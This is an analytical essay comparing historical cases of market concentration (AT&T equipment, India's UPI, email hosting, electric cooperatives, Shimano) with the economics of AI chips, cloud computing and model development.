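Search fits the critics' view less well. Google's share stayed at or above 80% from 2009 to 2020, even as people moved from desktop computers to phones. That shift might have let a new firm take over, but Google had bought Android in 2005 and paid Apple to be the default on the iPhone, and its share became even higher on phones than on computers. Generative AI is a second test, and this time Google faces well-funded rivals, but it also develops some of the leading models and can offer them through Chrome, Android and its search page.

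Even if the critics are right about search, replacing a dominant firm does not necessarily disperse control. Facebook took over most of MySpace's users, and Google became more dominant than AltaVista had ever been. Wu and his critics disagree mainly about how long a dominant firm lasts, and a business that depends on such a firm may fail before it can benefit from the firm's replacement.

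## Where control stayed dispersed, and under what conditions

Electricity, telephony, PC operating systems, cloud computing and web search all ended with a few firms in control, so these cases alone cannot show which shared feature was the cause. Economies of scale, for example, might be just as common in industries that never consolidated. Premise 2 of the argument from precedent attributes concentration to features that modularity does not remove, and testing it requires cases that turned out differently. In the telephone system, one layer opened to many makers while the rest stayed a monopoly. Indian digital payments and email both have shared rules and many suppliers, but a few suppliers do most of the business. American electric cooperatives are monopolies owned by their customers. In the bicycle industry, one firm gained control by making part of the bicycle less modular.

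### Telephone sets and modems

Until 1968, AT&T's tariff, the list of prices and conditions that it filed with regulators, banned customers from attaching any device to its network that the telephone company had not supplied. Although a telephone set was easy to separate from the network, only the telephone company had the right to connect one. In Arizona, this gave the company a monopoly on the equipment at the customer's end of the line, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals (1982).

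Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone that linked mobile radios to the telephone network. The user placed an ordinary telephone handset on the device, which passed sound between the handset and the radio without an electrical connection to the line. His company made about 4,500 between 1959 and 1966, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T warned customers that they faced penalties for using one. Carter sued, and the court referred the matter to the FCC.

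On 26 June 1968, the FCC unanimously ruled that the ban was unreasonable and had been unlawful from the start, as History of Computer Communications recounts. Telephone companies could still write rules to protect their network from damage. In a case about Puerto Rico's telephone company, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1977) quoted the Carterfone decision's test that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

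At first, AT&T's new tariff opened only part of the market. The FCC noted in a follow-up decision that customers still had to get any device that sent dialling signals, including the ordinary telephone, from the telephone company. They could attach a rival's modem, which turns computer data into sounds that a telephone line can carry, but they generally had to rent a protective device from AT&T with it.

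In April 1973, state regulators published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment had harmed service. History of Computer Communications reports that five weeks later the FCC said the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the phone companies'. The FCC's conclusion is more convincing, because a list of faults in one kind of equipment cannot show that the other kind fails less often. In 1974, the FCC asserted that its rules on connecting equipment overrode those of the states.

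The FCC then replaced AT&T's protective device with a registration system, which took full effect in 1977. Manufacturers had their products tested against published technical limits, registered them and sold them with a standard plug. Nine years after the right to connect was established, ordinary customers could use it, plugging these products into any line without asking AT&T. Although the local line remained a monopoly, many firms were soon selling telephones, answering machines and modems, and millions of people later used modems to reach Internet providers independent of AT&T.

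### UPI, a shared system with two large apps

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets people send money between bank accounts through any participating app. It carried 24.72 billion payments in November 2026, 21% more than a year earlier, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company regulated by the central bank, runs the system.

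*Growing Retail Digital Payments* (2025), a study by Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria for the International Monetary Fund, explains that a payment can involve four organisations. The payer's app sends a request, and NPCI's system tells the payer's bank to take the money out and the recipient's bank to put it in. The recipient may use a different app and bank from the payer. In a closed system, both people must use the same app.

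This made it easier for new apps to enter. One of today's large apps began by attracting only customers, while shops kept receiving payments through the apps they already had. An independent telephone company in 1900 could not do this because it had to sign up the people at both ends of every call. NPCI's own app, BHIM, at first handled more than half of UPI payments by value, but newer apps soon overtook it.

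Even so, two apps came to dominate. The figures below are shares of the number of payments, from Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026).

| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All others | 14.9% | 23.0% |

Copestake and colleagues suggest two reasons. Apps cannot charge for UPI payments, so many earn their money from loans and insurance. Customers who want those services may stay with an app even if another handles payments better. Apps may also have found ways to recreate a network effect. Some gave shops QR codes that only their own app could read, until the central bank banned such codes in 2020. Payer and recipient still use the same app in half of all payments. If people chose apps without regard to whom they pay, that figure would be a little under 40% with market shares like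 those of October 2024. Part of the gap may exist because different apps are popular in different regions.

In November 2020, NPCI announced that no app from an outside company could have more than 30% of UPI payments. Under its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), NPCI counts payments by the payer's app over the previous three months and sends a first warning at 25%. An app above 30% must stop accepting new customers, but existing customers can still use it to make payments. NPCI can grant exemptions.

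A freeze on new customers would work slowly. If the number of payments made with PhonePe stopped growing, the total number across all providers would have to rise by half to bring PhonePe's share down from 45% to 30%, which would take a little over two years at the current growth rate of 21% a year. It would probably take longer, because PhonePe's existing customers are likely to make more payments each year.

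NPCI has never enforced the cap on the two leaders. It moved the deadline from the end of 2022 to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026. On 30 November, Business Standard reported that a third, shorter delay was likely, but NPCI had not decided. One obstacle is that UPI payments carry no fee, so small apps lack that income to spend on attracting customers. NPCI had planned to charge merchants 0.4% on payments above 2,000 rupees from 15 October, but The New Indian Express' *NPCI defers 0.4% MDR on UPI transactions above Rs 2,000* (2026) reported that NPCI had postponed the fee until after the Diwali festival. The fee had still not begun by the end of November.

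PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, argues that his company's market share does not deter competitors, because there are no barriers to entry and 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI. Recent entrants give his argument some support. By May 2026, about two years after their launch, the apps Navi and super.money together had 5.5% of payments, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe Google Pay combined UPI market share drops below 80* (2026). But super.money belongs to Flipkart, one of India's largest online retailers, and Navi has the backing of a Flipkart founder, so their success does not show that a small firm could do the same.

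PhonePe and Google Pay also have limited power despite their large market shares. They cannot charge for payments, refuse money from a rival's customers or change the interface. NPCI, the regulated non-profit that runs UPI's central system, can do or allow all of these things, so it controls the bottleneck even though the app market is concentrated. Size does help the two leaders in one way, because NPCI cannot enforce its cap without turning away people who want to use the most popular apps.

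### Email and the cost of fighting spam

Email has no central system like NPCI's. The owner of an Internet domain, such as a company's web address, can run a mail server or name another firm's server in a public record. The owner can move the domain's mail to a new provider by changing that record, and everyone keeps the same address. But someone with a Gmail address has to give it up to leave Google.

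Fewer organisations now run their own mail servers. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the records of popular domains that receive mail and found that the share with their own server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. By then Google handled mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next named provider had 1.9%. Berezin, who works for a marketing firm, used a different list of popular domains before 2022, which may explain some of the decline but probably not all of it.

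It is less certain whether the two leaders' combined share is still growing. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) also checked how each server identified itself, because a record that appears to name a company's own server can lead to one of Google's. It found that Google served 28.5% of popular domains and Microsoft 10.8%, according to *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024). Together, these shares slightly exceed Berezin's total from five years later, but Berezin relies on the names in the records, so he probably misses some of the two firms' customers. In the 2021 study, the web-hosting company GoDaddy was the largest provider for less popular .com domains, with 29%.

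*Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, by Li, Lu and colleagues, reports a much higher figure. Among messages that passed through other servers between sender and recipient, Microsoft was on about 70% of the routes. The data came from one Chinese email provider and excluded messages that travelled directly, so this is not Microsoft's share of all email.

Spam is one reason for the shift to large providers. Nottingham argues that the technical measures against it have become so complex that many organisations would rather pay a specialist than run a server. APNIC's *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024) describes stricter requirements that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft announced in 2024 for people who run their own mail servers. Senders must publish records that help the recipient's server check where a message came from. Berezin sees a jump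 in the number of domains with one such record after Google and Yahoo brought in their rules. The two companies had in effect changed the practice of thousands of organisations that were not their customers.

Small operators disagree about how hard it is to get their mail delivered. Carlos Fenollosa gave up his own server after 23 years because his messages were no longer arriving. Spam Resource's *be your own mailbox provider and save* (2023) says that sending mail to Gmail is not hard for anyone who follows the instructions. But its author sent the new server's messages through an older server with a good reputation, which a newcomer would not have. Florian Holzbauer and colleagues tested mail delivery more systematically and found problems between large and small operators, according to SBA Research's *USENIX ATC 2022* (2022).

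A sender cannot avoid the large providers by switching to another provider, because recipients choose their own. By Berezin's figures, someone who writes to ten popular domains picked at random has less than a 1% chance of avoiding both Google and Microsoft. These companies therefore have little control over customers who own their domain and can leave, but considerable control over small email operators who need to reach those customers.

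### Electricity companies that belong to their customers

In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power company. Private utilities thought lines to scattered farms would be unprofitable. Starting in 1935, the federal government made low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers set up to build the lines themselves, and by the mid-1950s more than nine farms in ten had power.

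About 830 local cooperatives and 2,000 municipal and other public utilities serve more than a quarter of US electricity customers. Each normally has a monopoly in its area, so its customers have no more choice of supplier than Insull's had. But the members of a cooperative elect its board, usually with one vote each, and the cooperative eventually returns any surplus to them. Voters or their elected officials control most municipal utilities.

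Cooperative ownership also kept out the holding companies of the 1920s and their successors, because votes come with membership and are not for sale. Members can still agree to sell the whole business, and a few cooperatives have done so.

User ownership has weaknesses. In many cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of members vote in board elections, which leaves managers with little supervision. Many cooperatives also buy their power from a larger cooperative under contracts lasting decades. In 2016, Kit Carson Electric Cooperative in New Mexico left its supplier, Tri-State, at a cost of $37 million. Leaving was expensive even though Tri-State belonged to the cooperatives it supplied.

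A cooperative is still a centralising party under Nottingham's definition. Ownership of the cooperatives is dispersed across the country, but each one has a monopoly in its own area.

### How Shimano closed the bicycle drivetrain

A bicycle's drivetrain includes the chain, the sprockets it runs on, the derailleurs that move it between sprockets, and the levers that control the derailleurs. In the early 1980s, bicycle makers commonly combined drivetrain parts from several firms. Riders could correct for parts that did not match exactly by moving a lever until the chain settled on the sprocket they wanted.

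In the mid-1980s, the Japanese company Shimano introduced a bicycle gear lever that clicked into a fixed position for each gear. This made changing gear much easier, but the lever, derailleur and toothed wheels had to match. If the wheels are 5 millimetres apart and the derailleur moves the chain 2 millimetres per millimetre of cable, each click must pull 2.5 millimetres of cable. If a rival's derailleur moves the chain only 1.5 millimetres per millimetre of cable, the same click moves the chain 3.75 millimetres and leaves it between two wheels.

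*The Power of Integrality* (Sebastian Fixson and Jin-Kyu Park, 2008) describes how Shimano turned a competitive industry into a near-monopoly by making its product less modular. A firm that made only derailleurs or only chains had little to offer a bicycle maker that wanted a matched set. SunTour, Shimano's main Japanese rival, brought out its own clicking shift levers, but they worked less well, and SunTour lost most of its business.

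Better engineering may not have been the only cause of Shimano's success. SRAM, a small American maker of gear shifters, sued Shimano in 1990 over the discounts Shimano gave bicycle makers that bought all their drivetrain parts from it. The two companies settled out of court. SRAM later bought a German parts maker, developed its own complete drivetrains and became Shimano's main competitor.

The bicycle drivetrain is better evidence that a modular design may not last than that modular products come under concentrated control, since it had stopped being modular when Shimano took over. Christensen expected products to become more modular once they were good enough for their customers. But after decades of buying mix-and-match drivetrain parts, many customers preferred an integrated set when it did something new.

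### Six candidate conditions

These cases and the earlier ones suggest six conditions under which control might stay dispersed. Each is stated below as a prediction that one clear case could contradict.

1. If small suppliers can match the costs of large ones in every layer that users need, many suppliers will survive in each layer.
2. If no competitor controls the interface, no competitor will dominate the products that connect to it.
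3. If customers can switch cheaply or use several suppliers at once, no supplier will keep most of the market for long.
4. If a regulator makes the owner of a bottleneck connect its rivals on equal terms, rivals will win and keep a substantial share of the neighbouring layer.
5. If the owner of a bottleneck may not sell in a neighbouring layer, that layer will stay competitive.
6. If users own a bottleneck, it will not charge them more than its costs, even where they have no alternative.

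The evidence already counts against the first three conditions. Early telephone exchanges became more expensive per subscriber as they grew, yet a monopoly absorbed most of them. No competitor owns the interfaces of email, UPI or the web, yet control still became concentrated in each. Anyone can change search engine in seconds, but Google has kept most searches for well over a decade.

The prediction about a duty to connect has held up better. It was right for telephone sets, and for long-distance calls after the 1984 break-up of AT&T. The evidence from UPI is mixed, because newcomers have gained share but still have less than a quarter of payments. The break-up also supports the prediction about neighbouring layers, since the local companies could not sell long-distance service at first. But it introduced both rules together, so we cannot tell from it how much each contributed. Ownership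 by users has kept outside investors from profiting, although a badly run cooperative can have high costs.

The table shows which conditions hold in each of the ten cases. "Partly" means a condition holds only for some customers, some parts of the layer or some of the period.

| Case | Small efficient scale | Interface no competitor controls | Cheap switching or multi-homing | Enforced duty to connect | Owner kept out of next layer | Ownership by users | Control |
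|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 1900–1930 | No | No | No | No | No | No | Concentrated |
| Telephone service, 1907–1983 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Concentrated |
| PC operating systems, 1990s | No | No | No | No | No | No | Concentrated |
| Cloud computing, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Concentrated |
| Web search, 2009–2024 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Concentrated |
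| Telephone sets and modems, from 1977 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Dispersed |
| UPI apps, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Two large apps, limited power |
| Email hosting, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Two large providers, many small ones |
| Cooperative and municipal electricity | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Local monopolies that answer to users |
| Bicycle drivetrains, 1985–2000 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Concentrated |

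Telephone sets are the only case in which many competing firms came to share the market, and they meet four conditions. UPI apps meet three of them. A firm could make telephones in modest numbers and sell each one at a profit, but a UPI app has to spend money to attract customers it cannot charge for payments. This comparison suggests that an open interface and a duty to connect help most where small suppliers can also cover their costs.

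### Why ten cases prove little

Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of them. The scores are also judgments made after the outcomes were known. If the scale of a UPI app were rated as small, UPI and telephone sets would meet the same conditions but have different outcomes.

A more serious problem is that the five main cases were chosen because they consolidated. Suppose that 20 of 100 modular industries consolidate, and that large economies of scale exist in 16 of those 20 and in 64 of the other 80. Economies of scale are then equally common in both groups, at 80%, so they do not help predict which industries consolidate. Someone who studied only the 20 would find them in 16 and could easily mistake them for the cause. The five further cases reduce this problem but do not remove it, because they too were chosen for what they might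 show rather than at random.

Causes also overlap within each case. The cooperatives had cheap federal loans as well as user ownership, and Shimano had both a better product and its discounts.

Most of the evidence for six of the ten cases comes from the United States, which had private utilities and active antitrust courts. Other countries reached similar results in different ways. The British government created a telephone monopoly in 1912, when the Post Office took over almost all service, whereas network effects and acquisitions helped create the American one.

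### Comparisons within one technology

Comparing two layers of the same system avoids some of these problems. Telephone sets and local lines had the same owner, customers and regulators, but many firms came to make sets while the lines remained a monopoly. Unlike sets, telephone lines are expensive to duplicate, as electricity wires are.

At each layer, the owner could also refuse to connect rivals until the law required it to. For local lines, that requirement came with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

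| | Owner could refuse rivals | Law required connection |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone sets (small efficient scale) | The telephone company supplied nearly all sets | Many makers competed |
| Local lines (large efficient scale) | One company in almost every town | Rivals won a minority of lines, mostly by leasing them |

Competition flourished only where small-scale production was viable and the law required connection. Telephone sets met the first condition, but their market stayed closed while AT&T could refuse to connect them. Few new owners of local lines emerged even after connection became a legal duty. This comparison is the best evidence here for Premise 2, because it suggests that economies of scale can keep a layer concentrated even when the law has opened its interface. It also limits the premise, since AT&T's control over sets came from a rule that regulators could remove. The comparison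 is imperfect because the two changes came almost thirty years apart, and by the late 1990s mobile phones were beginning to compete with local lines.

Similarly, many firms made personal computers, but one firm supplied the operating system. A legal duty to connect is not always necessary for control to stay dispersed. No law required IBM to help the makers of clones, but being able to copy its start-up code was enough for them to compete.

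After India's central bank ordered payment systems to connect, a large closed payment app joined UPI. Copestake and colleagues compared districts where that app had been popular with districts where it had not. Over the next year, monthly digital payments to merchants rose by 8 rupees more per person in the districts where the app had been popular, an increase equal to over 80% of those districts' earlier average. Connecting the networks made digital payments much more useful, but most of them still went through a few apps.

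## Whether AI services share the features that consolidated earlier technologies

Many firms began making telephone sets because a small factory could make them profitably and the law required AT&T to connect them to its network. Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that AI services depend on at least one layer where conditions favour a few large suppliers. At the end of 2026, this is true of advanced chips and largely true of data centres. The case is weaker for the models themselves, where prices have so far fallen and many new developers have entered despite high training costs.

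### Pooled learning and the size of a provider

Drexler's 2019 report contains a strong argument that favors large suppliers, though he presents it as a point about engineering. Unlike children, who must each learn arithmetic for themselves, AI agents can pool their experience, and a developer can copy a learned skill to every agent by download. Drexler reasons that if N agents pool what they learn, the time they need to gather a given amount of experience falls as 1/N, and so does each agent's share of the training cost. Each agent also needs less supervision if a person has to advise on each common situation only once. If the developer promptly fixes the cause of each new error, the chance that a particular agent will encounter that error is at most 1/N.

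Suppose two companies rent out agents that answer customers' calls. Each company must spend $100 million on training and collect 100 million hours of experience before its agents are reliable. Each agent works ten hours a day. People must also advise the agents on 50,000 unfamiliar situations, at a cost of $200 per situation.

| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
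| Time to collect the experience | 10 days | 1,000 days |
| Training cost per agent | $100 | $10,000 |
| Cost of human advice per agent | $10 | $1,000 |
| Running cost per agent | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost per agent | $5,110 | $16,000 |

The small provider's costs are more than three times as high. But a third company with 500,000 agents would spend $5,220 per agent, only about 2% more than the leader. Pooling therefore sets a minimum size for an efficient provider, and a big market may have room for several. The difference in speed lasts longer, because a company always gathers experience twice as fast as a rival half its size, but it matters only while the agents still learn from extra experience.

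The small provider can also avoid most of the training bill by renting a model from a company that has already trained one.

### One model under many services

Most makers of AI services now build on someone else's general model, and the 2019 report was later criticized for overlooking this possibility. A reader of the report might picture developers training a separate model from scratch for each task, which would cost $5 billion for 50 tasks at $100 million each. A developer could instead train one foundation model for $1 billion and adapt it to each task for $2 million, for a total of $1.1 billion. Adding another service would then cost $2 million.

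Services can still be as specialised as Drexler expected, but nearly all of them would be built on a few general models, and a flaw in one of those models could spread to every service built on it. According to the same criticism, few firms will supply such models, because a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would win almost no customers. Drexler could hardly have foreseen all of this, since his report appeared at the start of 2019, when researchers had only just begun to adapt general language models for specialised uses.

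Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe the same arrangement in terms of costs. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train the general model, a much smaller one to adapt it to each use, and a low cost each time it answers a request. The computing alone for Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model, cost an estimated $130 million. The large fixed cost creates economies of scale. It also creates *economies of scope*, which are savings from making several products together, because the same model can correct an essay, plan a holiday and find errors in computer code.

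### How finely AI divides

Researchers already disagreed in 2019 about whether one system should do many tasks. Hanson applied the economics of "make or buy", which holds that a firm does best to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if a contract with an outsider would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Most scholars therefore do not expect firms to grow without limit, and Hanson saw no reason for AI to be an exception. He compared those who expected one huge AI system to novice programmers, who often underestimate how hard it is to build large software without dividing it into parts. He partly blamed policy for the growth of very large technology firms, including regulations whose fixed costs burden small firms more heavily.

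Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, drew the opposite lesson from recent work in machine learning. Programs that learned a whole task from examples had overtaken programs that people had divided into stages, first in computer vision and then in language. Shah expected collections of services to come first because they need less computing power, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them later at most tasks.

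Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, gave two further reasons. The first is that many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his essay, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how separate services for understanding and for writing would share that work. The second is that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many AI services need similar abilities, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once, in a single system.

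Drexler partly anticipates this objection. He doubts that it would be efficient to train one undifferentiated system on everything from witty conversation to driving. A system trained only on roads may rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so he concludes that a car should draw on a separate component with a broad understanding of people. But this example also supports his critics, because it shows that knowledge from one setting is useful in another, which is how a foundation model gains much of its value.

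Shah and Ngo have been mostly right about training since 2019. General language models now translate, summarise and write programs, tasks that once needed separate systems. Drexler's expectation fits the finished products better, since a coding agent relies on ordinary programs to search files and run tests, and companies often divide large jobs among several agents. Some models also contain specialised parts. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in late 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. But DeepSeek trained all the parts together, so this division of labour does not disperse control.

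Hanson's reasoning about firms has held up among companies that build services on general models. A travel company does not need to own the model behind its booking assistant, because it can buy access by the request. Training the general model has turned out to be the indivisible part of AI, and the scale of that training need not determine the size of the firms that use the model.

### The dispute over natural monopoly

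A market *tips* when one supplier's lead begins to reinforce itself and rivals drop out. Korinek and Vipra worry that AI could follow the path of online platforms, where many firms competed at a loss for years until a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. They point out that the number of developers a market can support depends on how fast demand grows relative to costs. Spending on computing for leading models had grown about threefold a year over the previous 15 years.

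If customers together pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $1 billion a year on training, the market has room for ten developers. If training costs triple and the $10 billion only doubles, there is room for six. If the $10 billion quadruples instead, there is room for thirteen.

Some developers have already given up. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon soon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for these deals.

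*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib 2026), an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, rejects the comparison. It responds to the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who see features of a natural monopoly in AI and want the government to consider regulating it like a utility. The two sides agree on more than the essay's title suggests.

| Force | Korinek and Vipra | Goldstein and Salib |
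|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Large, with fixed costs rising fast | Modest compared with the size of the market |
| Network effects | Much weaker than for online platforms | Weak |
| Data from users | Useful, but not the main source of better models | Nearly irrelevant to current training methods |
| Differences between products | Leading models were close substitutes in 2024 | Large enough that some people will pay for more than one |

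Goldstein and Salib dismiss user data as a source of concentration because training has changed. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and a program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress depends on good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, and developers do not automatically get either from running a popular chatbot. This removes much of the feedback loop that may have protected Google's search engine, in which users' data improves a product and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the loop could return for work that a computer cannot simulate, such as an electrician's.

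Goldstein and Salib's argument about fixed costs is less complete. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two firms could. Goldstein and Salib suggest that OpenAI might spend $1 billion to train a model and about $5 billion to run it, against yearly revenue of more than $13 billion. One firm could then serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms that split the same customers would spend $7 billion because each would train its own model. This is a natural monopoly by the strict definition. The figures do support the weaker claim that revenue is high enough to pay for several competing models, which matters more in practice.

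Even that claim depends on what counts as a fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib attribute leading developers' losses mainly to research and expansion. But developers have to pay for research before every new model to stay among the leaders, so much of this spending is part of the cost of competing.

They place most weight on "fast followers", developers that offer nearly the best performance a few months later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on the final training of V3, which performed much better than GPT-4. That figure excludes earlier research, though others can now build on it. Google's history also supports the case that new companies can enter the market and compete. In 2017, Google had just invented the design behind modern language models and had more money and computers than any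 start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model would still cost about $595 million to match six months later and $125 million after two years. A competitor that follows quickly must therefore save money in another way, for example by accepting a slightly weaker model. Performance rises slowly with computing power, so a model trained with a tenth as much may be good enough for many customers. The essay is persuasive about the market for models just below the best, but less so about the market for the best. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, which they describe in a footnote as substantially more concentrated.

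### Chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors at 90% for 2023. Neither figure covers other kinds of chips, such as those Google designs for its own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI computing is lower.

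Designing a new chip takes years and a large fixed investment, and manufacturing it is even harder. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Governments have tried to reduce this dependence. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for its chip industry in 2022, the European Union planned €43 billion in 2023, and a more recent Chinese fund holds $47.5 billion. None of these programmes has yet removed the need for TSMC.

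A developer that wants to leave Nvidia must also move away from CUDA, the software that programmers use to control Nvidia's chips. Programs tuned for CUDA need more work to run well on another maker's chips. The largest customers can afford this work. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. If adapting a program costs $20 million and another chip is 10% cheaper, a company that spends $2 billion a year on chips would recover the cost in about five weeks, while one that spends $2 million a year would take 100 years.

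A few giant buyers can therefore choose between competing chip designers, but they still depend on TSMC and ASML because Nvidia's and Google's chips come from the same factories.

### Cloud computing for AI

Amazon, Microsoft and Google still lead the cloud market, although AI has brought in a few well-funded newcomers. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. The companies have since raised their own spending plans further. If an AI chip costs $30,000, a data centre with 100,000 of them needs $3 billion for chips, plus the cost of the building and its electricity supply.

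In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, an assessment for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters and Kullas (2026) still consider computing power the most significant bottleneck in AI. A large provider can keep its chips in use by serving chatbot users during the day and training models at night, while a small one with a single kind of customer has to pay for idle chips.

Large AI developers have reduced their dependence on any one cloud. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position against OpenAI while developing its own rival models. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others. Several clouds also sell the same leading models, so a business can sometimes switch clouds and keep its model, though it still bears the other costs of switching.

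Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power, and compete with it. The OECD fears that firms active in several layers of the AI supply chain will favour their own products or give partners better access to scarce computing power. Goldstein and Salib reply that the effects of such integration are hard to predict, since Google created competition for Nvidia by designing its own chips.

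### Models and the price of entry

The evidence from the market for models mostly favours the optimists. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of available text models rose from 22 to 453. To see how many developers matter to customers, the OECD also counts those with a model that offers the highest quality at its price. There were eight, up from two about three years earlier, and a model typically kept that position for only a few months.

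Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same 27 months. Customers' bills may still have risen, because an AI agent works through many steps and so processes far more text than a chatbot does. If the price per word falls by 80% and an agent uses ten times as many words, the task costs twice as much.

How hard it is to enter this market depends partly on what a leading model costs. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed unusually direct evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress, and that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic clarified that this total includes reinforcement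 learning, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more.

If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a final training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Dozens of companies and governments could afford that. But the estimate excludes failed runs, salaries and the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the research can be expensive even when the final run is affordable.

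Newcomers benefit from better algorithms only if they can learn them. Korinek and Vipra note that most AI developers published their methods freely until ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and that competition has since made them more secretive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a recent example. METR, an independent evaluator, saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers move faster.

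Some algorithms also help large developers more than small ones, even when everyone can read about them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new method makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. The large developer's advantage in effective computing power grows from 100,000 to one to about 364,000 to one.

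By Kaplan's figures, therefore, the barrier to entry lies less in the cost of a single training run and more in knowledge and the computing power needed to acquire it. An established developer can still enter by hiring researchers from a leading company, and Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding in 2023. A newcomer that rents enough chips for one run but lacks such researchers is in a much weaker position.

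### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra identify another force toward concentration, one with no close parallel in the earlier cases. A developer with the best model can use it to write programs and run experiments, which may help the developer build the next model sooner. The developer could then extend its lead, unless progress becomes harder too quickly.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributes most of the increase to help from AI. This shows that AI is speeding up AI development, which is the first half of the loop, but not that Anthropic is increasing its lead, because its rivals also use AI in their research.

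Faster progress can still make a constant delay a bigger disadvantage. Suppose a follower is always five months behind. If the leader's speed doubles, those five months cover as much progress as ten did before. Both developers then improve twice as fast, but the gap between the products they sell at any moment is twice as wide.

### Chinese open-weight models in American firms

Open-weight models weaken control over the model layer because anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. American companies have adopted many Chinese ones. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, published in November, found that firms choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the best in performance.

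IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two of the companies the committees studied. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food-delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the developers anything or signed a contract with them.

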